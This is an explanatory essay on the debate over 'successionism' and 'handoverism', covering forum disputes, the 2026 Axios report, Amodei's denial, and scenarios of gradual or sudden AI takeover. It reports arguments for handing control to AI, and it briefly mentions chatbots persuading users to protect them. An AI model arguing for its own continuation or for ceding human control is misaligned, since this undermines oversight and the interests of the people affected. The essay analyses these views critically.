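He starts from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what will happen and tries to reduce its errors. A person's beliefs can lead to conflicting predictions, which cause the discomfort called cognitive dissonance. An idea that removes the conflict is attractive even if it is false. If many people feel the same discomfort, they will keep remixing familiar ideas until some combination relieves it, and that combination can spread without anyone designing it.

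Kulveit thinks AI produces five kinds of discomfort:

- People who build advanced AI usually know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but want to see themselves as good.
- Human skill and achievement may soon matter much less, which is sad.
- Extinction is dreadful to think about.
- People like to be on the winning side of history.
- Centuries of progress have taught people to expect technology to improve their lives, and warnings about AI contradict this.

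Kulveit expects the pressure to be greatest on people close to AI development. Successionism relieves all of it at once by casting the builder as a hero on the right side of history and promising a good future. Kulveit says it is less common than less drastic ways to get relief, such as deciding that the risk is low or that the good guys should build AI first.

He sorts the ideas that people recombine into four groups.

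| Kind of idea | How it relieves the discomfort | One of Kulveit's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Contempt for humanity | Losing humanity seems less tragic | Faggella's remark that "dumb apes forever" would be a poor ending for life on Earth |
| Moral claims on behalf of AI | Succession seems fair, or even a duty | Moravec and Sutton comparing AIs to children |
| Inevitability | Defeat becomes destiny | An essay by the founders of the company Mechanize, who say the only choice is whether to hasten a technological revolution or wait for others to start it |
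| Admiration for power | The strong replacing the weak seems glorious | A manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen that paraphrases an Italian Futurist |

The last two examples do not express successionism. In the quoted passage, Andreessen writes that people will always be the masters of technology, which is close to the opposite. The Mechanize founders' revolution is the full automation of work by AI, which would replace workers but not necessarily humanity. Kulveit offers these quotations as material from which someone could build the ideology, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that everyone he quotes is a successionist.

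Kulveit adds that AI systems may now spread such ideas themselves. Chatbots that claim to be conscious and form attachments with users can persuade people to protect them, so those personas spread. Companies have the opposite effect when they train their products to seem harmless and content. He does not know which effect is stronger.

Kulveit's account is plausible, but he supports it with selected quotations rather than surveys or interviews. It better explains why a nervous engineer in 2025 might adopt successionism than why Moravec did in 1988, when machines were far from threatening anyone. One commenter thought that most successionists never feel the fear or sadness Kulveit describes, because their faith in progress keeps them from considering the downsides. Another argued that powerful AI is the best way to keep some intelligence alive in the solar system, and said he lacked the supposed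 temptation because he did not work in AI. Researchers could test the theory by checking whether people who build AI are more sympathetic to replacement than people in other jobs with similar philosophical opinions.

Kulveit calls successionist ideologies "false and dangerous", but he doesn't start with a rebuttal because, if people adopt these ideologies for relief, a good counterargument may not address the cause. He hopes that knowing about this process will work as a "weak antibody", so that people who discover an elegant solution to their worries about AI, with themselves as the hero, will stop and think.

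He does give some objections in an appendix. He argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so succession would require force or trickery. He also argues that humans could become much wiser, individually and together, and should do so before deciding whether to hand anything over. Finally, he accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then acting as if they had shown that the forms likely to happen by default are good. This criticism applies less to Faggella, who doubts that a worthy successor would appear by default.

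### Whether explaining a belief answers it

In the first comment under the post, a user whom other readers take to be Richard Ngo objected that it was bad form to psychologise political opponents before responding to their arguments. Ngo had discussed posthuman futures on Faggella's podcast. The commenter said that someone could write much the same post about belief in AI safety, and described Kulveit's analysis as a "new weapon" for one side, more sophisticated than calling worried people neurotic. The commenter would have preferred a neutral account of how ideologies spread, then a rebuttal of successionism, and then an explanation of its appeal.

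Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about the spread of beliefs in AI doom, and had notes for a post about them. He agreed that he could have used several ideologies as examples. He also said that almost any ideology tends to weaken when someone explains how it spreads. This admission is awkward, because a technique that weakens true and false beliefs alike cannot show whether successionism is true.

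Other readers easily applied the same technique to belief in AI risk. One cited the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that people enjoy believing in AI risk because it makes them feel they have secret, high-stakes insight. The person who selected Kulveit's post for promotion on LessWrong wondered whether expecting doom was comfortable for him too, because if catastrophe is nearly certain, it won't be his fault for not being good enough.

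Explaining why people hold a belief is a fair reply when their agreement is offered as evidence for it. For example, somebody might say that replacement must be acceptable because many AI experts accept it. Their agreement is weaker evidence if their jobs give them a strong motive to think so. But motives are irrelevant to an argument that listeners can check for themselves. Whether Sutton finds it comforting to claim that the most intelligent things gain power over time has no bearing on whether the claim is true.

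Kulveit answered that moral philosophy is hard enough that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position. He therefore expects that most successionists adopted the belief first and found the reasons later. This may be true of many of them, and of many people who oppose replacement. His analysis is most useful to people examining their own motives. Someone trying to change Sutton's mind would do better to start with the appendix.

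LessWrong advises first-time commenters to be careful about assuming other people's motives and to argue about ideas, not people. Kulveit mostly follows this advice because he describes pressures on a whole group, though he quotes named individuals. The site's staff promoted his post, so they evidently saw no breach.

Some readers wanted a harsher response. One commenter turned Kulveit's objections into slogans, then regretted "manufacturing ammunition". Another replied that survival requires winning, winning requires fighting, and fighting requires good ammunition. This second commenter complained that large podcasts still give successionism a platform and that it is "intellectually tolerated on sites like LessWrong". They thought there might be a place in public debate for calling its supporters "sick freaks" and telling them to stop trying to murder "our children".

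The complaint is accurate in that LessWrong apparently has no rule against the view and members do defend it there. But the site had also promoted a post that called the view dangerous, so tolerating the view did not mean endorsing it. The insult would probably break the EA Forum's rule on rudeness, while a polite argument for succession would not. The slogan would also be false about some of its targets, such as Sutton, who says change should be voluntary.

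### The forest and the chosen descendant

A 2026 LessWrong post, the first in a four-part series of about 19,000 words, combines explanation with argument. It separates "control successionism", the view that humans should no longer steer the future, from "experiential successionism", the view that a universe containing only AIs could be better than a human one. Its author thinks the mildest version of control successionism, in which AI allows new forms of government, is entirely reasonable.

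The author argues against the rest with a story about a forest. A stranger offers to replace its plants with plastic ones that are greener, smell better and rustle more. When you object that you like real plants, he asks which properties you like so that he can supply more of them. In the author's view, people cannot list everything they value about a forest, let alone about love or happiness, so an AI that maximised the items on the list could destroy the things they value that are not on it.

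Formal definitions of value also fail, because worthless outcomes can satisfy them. If value is complexity, and complexity means randomness, then a meaningless jumble has the most value. Maximising entropy would produce a dispersed cloud of gas, and minimising it would produce a frozen, motionless universe.

The author also gives cultural reasons for the view's appeal. In San Francisco, human life can look squalid beside gleaming driverless cars. Mathematically gifted people learn to love an abstract world that is tidier than the human one, and bureaucracies teach everyone to trust procedures over judgement. The author recommends countering the view with "territoriality", the idea that people may protect themselves and their descendants without first proving that this is best for the universe.

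The most persuasive defence of succession in the comments began by objecting to the image of a plastic forest. A better forest, the commenter wrote, would have living trees the size of redwoods, more animals and no mosquitoes. Logging and disease have already transformed most forests in the United States, and people accept such drastic changes. The commenter then imagined someone who has come to know a wise, compassionate AI and would prefer it to continue as their descendant, in place of biological children. This person is acting freely and out of ordinary affection, rather than maximising a formula.

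This is a better argument than Druggan's because it starts from consent and doesn't rely on enormous numbers. But each person's choice applies only to themselves. It would lead to human replacement only if everyone chose the same way, or if the AIs gradually crowded out the families of those who didn't.

The same commenter also argued that territoriality is self-defeating, because if people may pursue their own goals without justifying them, so may the founders of AI companies, and so may the AIs. The commenter anticipated the obvious reply, that a right to defend your own life does not include a right to take over other people's, and pointed out that humans could lose power gradually without anyone violating their property rights. Critch's scenario, in which companies automate one industry after another, is similar. Anyone who wants to prevent it needs an argument for collective limits on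 what AI companies may do, and territoriality does not provide one.

Another reader felt no more attached to humans 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AIs, and thought neither would share his values. This view weakens one reason for caring whether distant descendants are human, but gives no reason to endanger people alive now.

### Miller's case for moral stigma

Geoffrey Miller, the psychologist who warned that a significant minority of AI researchers welcome extinction, proposed a different response in a May 2023 essay on the EA Forum, entered in a contest about when AGI would arrive. He argued that most forecasts paid too little attention to the chance that the public would come to regard AI research as evil.

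Miller expected unemployment, sexual uses of AI and violent misuse to set off a backlash, which would then cut off four things that AI companies need:

- Talented people would leave for work that did not shame their families.
- Investors would avoid AI as many already avoid tobacco and weapons.
- Suppliers, from cloud computing firms to caterers, would refuse to deal with AI companies.
- Governments would find it easier to pass laws and sign treaties, as they did after the public came to abhor chemical weapons.

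As he described it, parents would disown children who worked in AI, spouses would divorce them and landlords would refuse to rent to them. He said being an AI researcher would be about as reputable as being a convicted sex offender.

In the essay, Miller said he was not taking a position on whether this backlash would be good. He was less neutral in the comments, where he called for "just the right amount" of stigma, meaning enough to pause AI for a few decades but not so much that researchers or business leaders got physically hurt. He has consistently rejected violence, partly because he thinks it discredits the cause behind it.

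Stigma has some advantages over dismissal or expulsion. No institution has to impose it, and it can reach people in other countries and people whose employers agree with them. If advanced AI really is likely to kill everyone, preventing that might matter much more than avoiding even severe unfairness to researchers.

Nobody can control the amount of stigma. The strangers who threatened Pianka and his student were not following anyone's plan. One of Miller's keenest supporters in the comments doubted that anyone could calibrate stigma, but he concluded that campaigners should be bolder. Another reader thought a broad backlash against AI extremely unlikely, because "AI" covers too many things for people to hate all of it.

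Stigma might also drive out the wrong people. Miller observes that after decades of stigma, fields such as behaviour genetics are now made up of disagreeable researchers with thick skins. He uses this to argue that AI researchers, who are used to admiration, would be easy to shame. It also suggests that those who care most about public opinion might leave first, while a successionist who considers human disapproval parochial might stay. Because Miller's proposal targets everyone developing advanced AI, it would also punish a safety-minded engineer for the opinions of a colleague who looked forward to human extinction.

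### The dispute over Miller's tone

In September 2025, Miller's own conduct drew criticism on LessWrong during a discussion about whether AI safety advocates could work with American conservatives. One user described him as a member of the community in good standing. Habryka disagreed, saying he appreciated some of Miller's work but thought Miller had broken too many norms of reasonable discourse, especially on X.

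Habryka quoted three of Miller's posts there. In one, Miller called someone a "sociopathic ghoul", and in another he compared a politician to a deformed traitor from ancient Sparta. None of the three mentioned AI. Habryka also said that Miller had hundreds of similar posts, including calls for violence. Another user searched and found Miller mostly speaking against violence. Habryka then looked for a clear example of a call for violence, did not find one, and apologised in case he was wrong.

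Miller replied that X is for "influence, persuasion, and impact" and that he writes differently there than on LessWrong. He also objected to the word "aggressive", which he thought should mean physical violence. The activist Charlie Kirk had just been shot dead, and Miller would not accept any comparison between strong words and murder. Habryka answered that "aggressive" commonly describes speech too, and that he had written his comment before he heard the news.

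One of Miller's defenders accused Habryka of double standards. On X, Habryka had called both a post about the ethics of eating honey and the people who shared it uncritically "completely insane". The defender asked whether "norms" were a pretext for excluding outsiders. Another participant agreed that communities tend to forgive harsh words from people they know. The defender also complained that Habryka swore more often than Miller, and Habryka replied that saying "fuck them" is much milder than telling a person he has a dark pit where his soul should be.

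Habryka gave an opinion about Miller's standing but did not announce a penalty. His opinion still carries weight because he is the head administrator. It concerned posts on a site he does not run, which are the forum equivalent of extramural speech.

If a forum judges members by their manner, a successionist who calmly explains why humanity should end may keep a better reputation than an opponent who is furious about it. Someone who believes that lives are at stake could reasonably find this perverse. But the alternative is to let moderators decide which side is allowed to be abusive. Provided moderators apply a rule about manner equally to their friends, it holds both sides to the same standard and leaves Miller free to make his whole case against AI developers.

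### Mechanize and the name "effective altruist"

A 2025 dispute on the EA Forum concerned Matthew Barnett's actions as well as his beliefs. He had left Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, to co-found Mechanize, which aims to automate work. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, called him a "sellout and traitor" on X. Barnett wrote on the forum that he still considered himself an effective altruist because he supported using evidence to improve the world and opposed discrimination based on species. He said slowing AI had become a "sacred" value in the movement.

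Some members supported his use of the name. One argued that effective altruism means finding "evidence based ways to do the most good", and that people who disagree about AI will sincerely reach opposite conclusions. Others replied that Barnett was no longer just expressing an opinion. One compared him to a philosopher who argues that existence is bad and then acts on it by becoming a serial killer, and said that academic freedom protects only the argument. The distinction between speech and conduct is sound, but starting a lawful company is very different from serial killing.

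One commenter also accused Barnett of breaking trust by accepting money for AI safety and then using the results to speed up AI. Another corrected this, saying that the funders had wanted a better understanding of AI trends, not necessarily a slowdown. Barnett denied misusing any grant and said that Mechanize did not plan to make meaningful use of his earlier work. When critics asked what "meaningful" meant, he called their treatment of the accusation cult-like, and later conceded that the phrase had not helped. This complaint would deserve an investigation whatever Barnett thought about the future of humanity.

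Downvotes nearly made the discussion harder to follow. Barnett's comment, which no moderator had restricted, at one point had a score of minus one. A critic who found his defence unpersuasive asked people not to vote it into the negative because it deserved a hearing. Voters can bury an unpopular opinion without having to give a reason, so the forum's openness depends on members like this critic as well as on its rules.

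Barnett has also written about replacement itself, arguing that future AIs may have interests that matter and that longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, favour humans out of bias. One reader accused him of moving between reasonable claims about AI welfare and the suggestion that extinction might be fine. Barnett answered that the death of every human would be "a devastating tragedy" but probably not astronomically bad, because a civilisation of AIs could continue. He opposes a pause in AI development partly because he thinks people would die waiting for the medical advances AI could bring.

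Part of this outlook is fairly common among effective altruists. In one EA Survey, 22% of respondents agreed that most of the expected value of the future lies in the experiences of digital minds or other nonbiological beings, and 47% disagreed. Among those who rated AI risk a top priority, slightly more agreed than disagreed. These answers do not measure support for replacement, because a person can believe this and still work hard to keep humans alive.

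Someone can want to automate all work without favouring human extinction, for example because they want people to live comfortably without jobs. Critch's scenario still gives critics a serious reason to fear that full automation would end badly, and they can fairly call Mechanize reckless if they think its founders have ignored that danger. But to call the founders successionists, critics would need evidence that the founders would welcome or accept humanity's replacement, and a plan to automate jobs is not evidence of that.

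## The 2026 dispute over handing control to AI

In autumn 2026, critics of the AI industry began accusing people at AI companies of planning to let AI systems take over society's important decisions, which the critics called handoverism. This was broader than accusing them of wanting humans gone. Someone can favour such a plan because they want humans to live well, so the accusation applied to many people who had never welcomed human extinction, and it was also useful to their competitors.

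### The AI Frontiers argument about utilitarians

The essay on utilitarian employees that AI Frontiers published on 9 September still concerned extinction. It divides successionists into accelerationists, who want as much intelligence and energy use as possible, and utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible. It calls the utilitarians more dangerous because their view sounds kind and they can discuss it openly at work. The argument has seven steps:

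1. Total utilitarianism is correct, so only the sum of wellbeing matters.
2. It makes no difference which species a being belongs to.
3. AIs may turn out to be sentient.
4. AIs could vastly outnumber humans and get more pleasure from the same amount of energy.
5. The greatest total would then come from giving AIs all the resources, including those that humans need.
6. Nobody can control the future precisely, so people may have to choose between guaranteeing human survival and keeping open the chance of an enormous total.
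7. Utilitarians who faced that choice might well accept the risk of human extinction.

Steps 1 and 2 state the theory. Steps 3 and 4 are speculative, and the essay concedes that nobody has conclusive proof of AI sentience. Step 4 is a version of the "utility monster", a thought experiment that critics of utilitarianism invented to show that the theory must be wrong. The monster turns resources into pleasure so efficiently that utilitarians would have to give it everything. Step 7 is a prediction about how real people would behave, so it needs evidence about them.

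The essay's evidence consists mostly of personal connections. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, shared a house in 2016 with Holden Karnofsky, a founder of two central effective altruist organisations who now works at Anthropic. Karnofsky is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president. Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on the personality of its AI model, Claude, used to be married to William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism. These connections don't show that any of them accepts total utilitarianism, let alone its most extreme conclusion. Effective altruists also disagree about how much of the future's value lies in digital minds, as the EA Survey found.

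The essay also quotes two people on AI control, both of whom it connects with Forethought, a think tank, rather than with an AI developer. Matthew Adelstein argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they are more likely than humans to answer moral questions correctly. Tom Davidson wrote that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. The essay acknowledges that he was comparing AI with a single human ruling the world. His comparison does not imply that he wants either outcome.

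A utilitarian's best reply would attack the step from the theory to the gamble. Suppose that keeping humans alive, and able to change course, would cost 0.01% of the wellbeing that sentient AIs could enjoy. If the AIs turned out to feel nothing, surviving humans could discover the mistake and still create a good future, whereas a universe of unfeeling machines would contain no wellbeing at all. Let *q* be the probability that the AIs feel nothing, *V* the value of a future full of happy AIs, and *W* the value of the future that humans could rescue. Keeping humans is the better choice if

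*q* × *W* > (1 − *q*) × 0.0001 × *V*.

If *W* equals *V*, a *q* of just over 0.01% is enough. Even if *W* is a thousandth of *V*, a *q* of about 9% is enough, and claiming more than 90% confidence that a machine has feelings would be rash. A utilitarian could add that anyone who secretly released an AI to overrule a public vote would also risk its having bad values, because nobody yet knows how to verify an AI's values.

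This reply is a strong argument against haste, but it protects humans only as long as the doubt lasts. If researchers proved that AIs were capable of great happiness, the calculation could favour AIs over humans, so the reply will not reassure anyone who thinks people matter for their own sake. The essay's preferred theory, Eigenism, avoids this problem by weighting each person's concern for others by how closely connected they are. But the head of an AI company who followed it might favour his friends over the rest of humanity.

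### How "handoverism" entered the debate

The blogger Scott Alexander uses "handoverism" to mean the view that humans should put their own interests first, but that AIs with the right values might serve those interests best by being in charge. It is unclear who coined the word. By 21 October Alexander was defending the idea in Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*. He complained that some critics were lumping him in with "true" successionists, who would have AIs take over by killing humans or trampling on their interests. He thinks such a takeover would be very bad.

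Alexander describes five versions of handover, from weakest to strongest: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The weakest, Kemalist AI, is a response to the fear of human tyrants. A would-be dictator today needs workers and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. Once AIs do their jobs, a president or a handful of officials could seize power permanently. Alexander's remedy is to make military AIs loyal to democracy itself and not to any person. He admits that this is already a form of handover, and that it is more final than relying on human soldiers.

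In the second version, voters may elect an AI as president. In the third, each citizen has an AI that votes on their behalf, and they can overrule it. The fifth version goes much further. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes Alexander as saying that if people had satisfied themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction "for itself and for humanity".

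Alexander defends all this by comparing government to a service such as rubbish collection, which people would happily automate if robots did it better. The comparison works best for the AI president and the voting assistants. It works less well for the fifth version, because nobody could dismiss that AI the way residents can dismiss a bad rubbish collector.

On 22 October Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, gave a lecture at Harvard against what he called the "silent consensus". The published text, OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, describes a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can. Human managers only slow it down, so its owners have a strong incentive to stop intervening. If this happens throughout the economy, competition forces humans to give up control of commerce, and the market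 may come to serve machines' demands more than people's. Ball says people in the industry usually leave this vision unsaid, so others can discern it "only by implication".

Ball's scenario is close to Critch's and deserves attention as a forecast. It is harder to assess as an accusation, because a person can't easily deny a belief that others infer from his silence. The phrase also covers both people who look forward to the end of human control and people who merely assume it will come.

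Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer who had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, published her essay on 11 November. She quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but he could see no other option after superintelligence, and he feared extinction more. Teslo distinguishes handoverists from people who welcome extinction and says that successionism doesn't seem common. She mainly objects that even the futures people describe as good leave no clear place for democracy, and that most of humanity has not consented to them.

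The word then spread quickly. According to Parekh's (2026) newsletter post *AI*, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley brought it to a larger audience on 16 November, days before Anthropic's stock market flotation. Alexandr Wang of Meta made his statement against a handover on a Sunday soon afterwards, probably 22 November. Common Dreams reports that he wanted a future in which "all humans have greater agency and empowerment", and thought the whole industry would have to change course to achieve it.

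### The Axios report and Amodei's denial

On 25 November the news site Axios reported that executives at other AI companies were objecting to a common view inside Anthropic. According to its unnamed sources, the view was that humanity should surrender "some decision-making power" to superintelligent AI.

Other outlets summarised the claim in different ways. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* describes a consensus among some employees associated with Amodei that humans will and should hand over authority safely rather than fight to keep it. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that some employees believe humanity may eventually need to hand over certain decisions. The first summary describes people who want a handover, but the second would also fit people who dread one. Readers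 cannot tell which is right without the employees' own words.

Axios also cited Amodei's public statements, according to a Japanese summary, HeadTopics' *Anthropic創設者がAI統治に関するAxios報道を反論 人間による制御の重要性を強調*. In a February 2026 interview with the *New York Times*, he spoke favourably about entrusting AI with important decisions that affect people's lives and safety. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* mentioned a possible future in which superintelligent AI distributes economic resources. The interview is weak evidence, since a driverless car also makes decisions on which lives depend. The essay is more relevant, because an AI that distributed economic resources would hold a great deal of political power, but mentioning this possibility does not show that he recommended it.

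Amodei replied on X the same day. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will", and said that handing governance to AI was a terrible idea. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have for thousands of years promised faster and better decisions than democracy can provide. He thinks people should reject autocracy even if that promise is true, and should reject rule by AI for the same reason. He added that he has often defended unpopular views and would have defended rule by AI in public if he supported it.

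He distinguished governing people from doing tasks such as driving a car, designing a drug or writing software. He said that automating tasks can save lives but can also cost jobs, and that society may want to slow some of it down. The distinction fails when an AI designs the next generation of AI, because this is a software task that could determine whether anyone can control later systems. Amodei accepted that such work may need limits, and said Anthropic did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision.

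In a survey of the dispute on 4 December, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the reply in full and found that it matched Amodei's other public statements. The closest thing to an exception was a slide from a 2023 Anthropic presentation, but he noted that Amodei was not the speaker. Mowshowitz also thought Axios's framing was uncharitable, because everyone who lets an AI agent write code has handed it some decisions.

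Others were less satisfied. *Obsolete*, a newsletter critical of the industry, drew attention to an internal slide that had come out in litigation. According to the newsletter, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote the slide, asking what the company's vision was for a better world and adding in brackets "utopia ruled by god in a box". The phrase is alarming, but it is several years old and could be a proposal or a joke. The words "in a box" suggest that somebody keeps the god contained. *Obsolete* was right to ask publicly whether Kaplan and Amodei disavowed the phrase.

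The newsletter's main objection is that, if Amodei believes in democratic control, the public should first decide whether anyone may build AI that can replace human labour. Amodei told CBS in September that he favoured some kind of joint oversight by elected governments, but that this would take years. He has also written that very powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027. If both estimates are right, democratic control will come too late. That is a serious criticism of his plan, but it does not show that he wants AI to rule.

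In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, posted on LessWrong on 5 December, Williams (2026) argued that it was reasonable to infer Amodei's support for a handover from his writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Williams said the view was mainstream among effective altruists, and cited an estimate by Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community holds it. That figure appears to be one observer's impression, like the estimates of how common successionism is. The statements by Amodei's colleagues are evidence about their own views, and would count against him only if he had endorsed them or acted on them.

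Two well-known safety researchers had also taken positions by then, though Mowshowitz only paraphrases them. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, rejected the silent consensus. If the paraphrase is accurate, at least one prominent Anthropic employee does not share the view that Axios called common there. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has worked on safety at OpenAI, wants humans to keep control by using trustworthy AIs to monitor the others and stay ahead of them. He thinks the industry will quickly lose control on its current path.

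Mowshowitz concluded that most companies don't want a handover but have no good plan for avoiding one. The only alternative he knows of that isn't worse than a handover is not building superintelligent AI. His judgement is about where the companies' plans lead, and their leaders could accept it without ever having wanted AI to take charge.

### Four positions under one name

Critics have accused people who hold at least four different positions of "handoverism", though not always by that name. The table includes only people whose own statements show which position they hold.

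| Position | Who has taken it | What to ask them |
|---|---|---|
| Let AI make some decisions, and keep the power to take them back | Amodei, on driving, drug design and software | Could people still manage without the AI? |
| Hand over decisions permanently, for people's benefit | Alexander, in the strongest of his versions at Astral Codex Ten | Who would check the AI, and who would have to agree? |
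| Expect to lose control, without wanting to | The laboratory employee whom Teslo quotes | What would you do to prevent it? |
| Want AI to inherit the world | Sutton | May people refuse? |

Researchers who study the danger also hold the third position. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (January 2025) describe how AI could weaken human influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden takeover. They argue that voting and consumer choice lose their force as AI replaces human labour and thought, and they present this as an existential risk. Jan Kulveit, the paper's first author, also wrote the LessWrong post that called successionist ideologies dangerous, so it would be wrong to count him as a supporter of human replacement just because he expects something similar to happen.

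Several people don't fit in the table. Wang and Ball reject a handover outright. Adelstein favours handing over control, but it is unclear from what AI Frontiers quotes whether people could take it back. Ginevra Davis, who spoke at Faggella's San Francisco symposium, comes close to the fourth position when she writes, in an essay that Teslo quotes, that "man evolved to mine the silicon". The line makes replacement sound like humanity's purpose, but someone should ask her whether she would choose it.

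It can be hard to tell whether a decision is revocable. Each owner in Ball's scenario could take back control of his company, but the first to do so would lose business to the others. A government that had let AI run its benefits system for twenty years might still have the legal right to switch the AI off, but no staff who knew how to run the system themselves. Someone who sincerely supports only revocable delegation may therefore still help bring about a permanent handover.

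Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wants the government to require AI companies to report how much of their AI development they have automated, according to Mowshowitz. This is a more practical response than asking what developers believe. The reports would reveal a company that was losing control of its research, whatever its staff thought about the future.

### Who gains from the accusation

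OpenAI competes directly with Anthropic and has made human control part of its public message. Its *Introducing AI Futures* includes the principle that human institutions should "retain primacy in the direction of world affairs". The company also published Ball's lecture, with a note that the views were his own. Mowshowitz thinks the "top AI executives" in the Axios report were mostly people repeating OpenAI's line.

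Ball's remedies could benefit his employer too. The Harvard Salient, a student publication, ran a hostile account of the lecture, *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, which reports that he suggested restricting knowledge of advanced AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. Its writer concluded that a few companies, presumably including OpenAI, would end up with a monopoly. However, it would be odd for a company to seek nationalisation out of greed, and Ball may simply believe what he said.

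OpenAI is vulnerable to the same charge. In May 2026 its head, Sam Altman, wrote that the company wanted to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them". But in a 2017 blog post quoted in The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, he said humans could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or find a way to merge with machines. He preferred the merger, so it would be unfair to quote only the first half, just as it would be unfair to treat Kaplan's slide as Anthropic's settled policy. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon also observed that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but organisations of every kind end up giving more of themselves to AI because it brings success.

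Meta benefits if customers and politicians see it as the company that puts people first. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with the main point of Wang's statement but pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that the government should force it to. Musk, whose company xAI also competes with Anthropic, has said superintelligence would leave people "like pet Labradors". Readers disagree about whether his "biological bootloader" post welcomed replacement.

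Anthropic had reasons to deny the charge whether or not it was true. It had just sold shares to the public, and few voters or investors would welcome a plan to put AI in charge. Amodei accused competitors of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they talk about human agency while selling products that automate more and more work. He said Anthropic's approach to automation was not fundamentally different from theirs. His criticism is fair, but it also suits Anthropic, which sells the same kind of product.

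According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic's competitors worried privately that talk of ceding control would intensify the political backlash against AI. They may therefore have wanted to silence the idea as much as refute it. If employees stop mentioning a handover, the public will hear less about it, and all the companies can go on automating as before.

### Keeping the definition from stretching

An accusation with a commercial motive may still be true, but the motive is a reason to check it carefully. If a conference barred speakers who support human replacement, and organisers accepted inferences from a person's moral theory, friends or product plans, a company could use the rule against almost any competitor. Torres's broad definition of pro-extinctionism already covers Altman and Amodei, and a definition that included delegating "some decision-making power" would cover anyone who uses an AI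 agent.

The evidence also became less direct as the accusation spread. Sutton's critics could quote a public talk he gave. AI Frontiers relied heavily on employees' connections, Ball on what people left unsaid, and Axios partly on sources it did not name. Journalists may need anonymous sources to report on a secretive company, and their reports can justify asking questions. But a professional society that wants to penalise someone needs that person's own statement, with enough context to show what it meant, and should hear the person's response before deciding. Employees of the person's competitors should not take part in the decision.

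A community would also have to decide whether the rule covers a permanent handover that leaves humans alive. Human replacement includes humans losing control of the future, so Alexander's fifth version counts, even though he supports it for people's sake. But his reasons are quite different from Sutton's, and treating them alike would punish Alexander for proposing a way to protect people from dictators. A community that mainly objects to disregard for human interests should limit its rule to people who would accept replacement even if humans were worse off.

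Such a narrow rule would be easier to evade, because a successionist could start calling himself a handoverist. If organisers suspected this, they could ask him whether people should be able to take control back if they changed their minds, and whether he would still favour AI control if it were bad for people. Amodei's published statements imply that he would answer yes to the first question and no to the second. Alexander might give up the power to reverse the decision, but he puts human interests first, so he should also answer no to the second question. Sutton's "would be OK" already amounts to a yes to the second question, whatever he calls his view.

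## Whether holding the view makes someone unfit for a role

Someone who has said plainly that humanity's replacement would be acceptable, as Sutton has, may still be an excellent colleague. Critics who would exclude him anyway compare his view to wanting one ethnic group gone, or say that nobody should trust him with dangerous work. They also object that he is willing to risk other people's lives.

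### The comparison with replacing one people

Readers of Scott Alexander's blog argued about whether it was strange of Musk to fall out with Page over the future of humanity. One imagined a man who said that it would be good to replace all Chinese people with robots, and that he intended to do it. Hardly anyone would find it strange to shun this man, even if he had no chance of succeeding. The reader asked why shunning him should become strange if he wanted to replace all of humanity.

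The comparison is persuasive partly because the man stated an intention, while Sutton and Druggan announced no plan to replace anyone. But most people would still avoid the man if he had only said that it would be good, so this difference does not settle the reader's question.

A successionist can reply that he hates nobody. Someone who wants a particular people gone usually thinks they are inferior, and is likely to treat them unfairly when he marks their exams or reviews their papers. A successionist's colleagues have no such reason to fear him, because he holds the same opinion of all of them. Some successionists are motivated by affection. Another of Alexander's readers asked why people who would love an adopted child could not love one they built from electronic components.

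This reply removes the worry about discrimination but not about danger. An official who calmly planned to destroy a people because others would make better use of their land would be as dangerous as one who hated them. Affection for the successors doesn't reduce the danger much either, since settlers who drove out native peoples often loved the children who inherited the land.

People also react differently when a speaker includes himself among those to be replaced. One reader said he would be repulsed by a Jew who was fine with the destruction of Jews, but a thousand times less than by a non-Jew who said the same. A speaker who expects to die with everyone else is at least not sacrificing others for his own benefit. However, his willingness to die gives him no authority over other people's lives, and it could make him harder to deter. Some supporters of replacement may expect to be spared.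 The biologist at Faggella's New York meeting thought a select group would survive, and one of Alexander's readers compared such people to admirers of monarchy who picture themselves as courtiers.

The best reply is that succession could be voluntary. If someone hoped that one minority would freely choose to have no more children, most people would still find this sinister, because it singles that group out. Benatar has the same hope about everyone, and that is a gloomy philosophical position people can discuss with him. So the comparison fails against a successionist who really would let everyone refuse, though it works much better against one who thinks refusal is selfish or pointless.

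Readers also disagreed about how likely the danger had to be to justify ending a friendship. One had attended a large machine learning conference where most people he met put the chance of an AI catastrophe before 2040 at a few percent at most. He found it odd to end a friendship over something so far-fetched. Another answered that nobody would open a package with a 3% chance of containing a bomb. A third pointed out that Page's opinion could have practical consequences because he ran Google, which was buying its way to the front of AI research.

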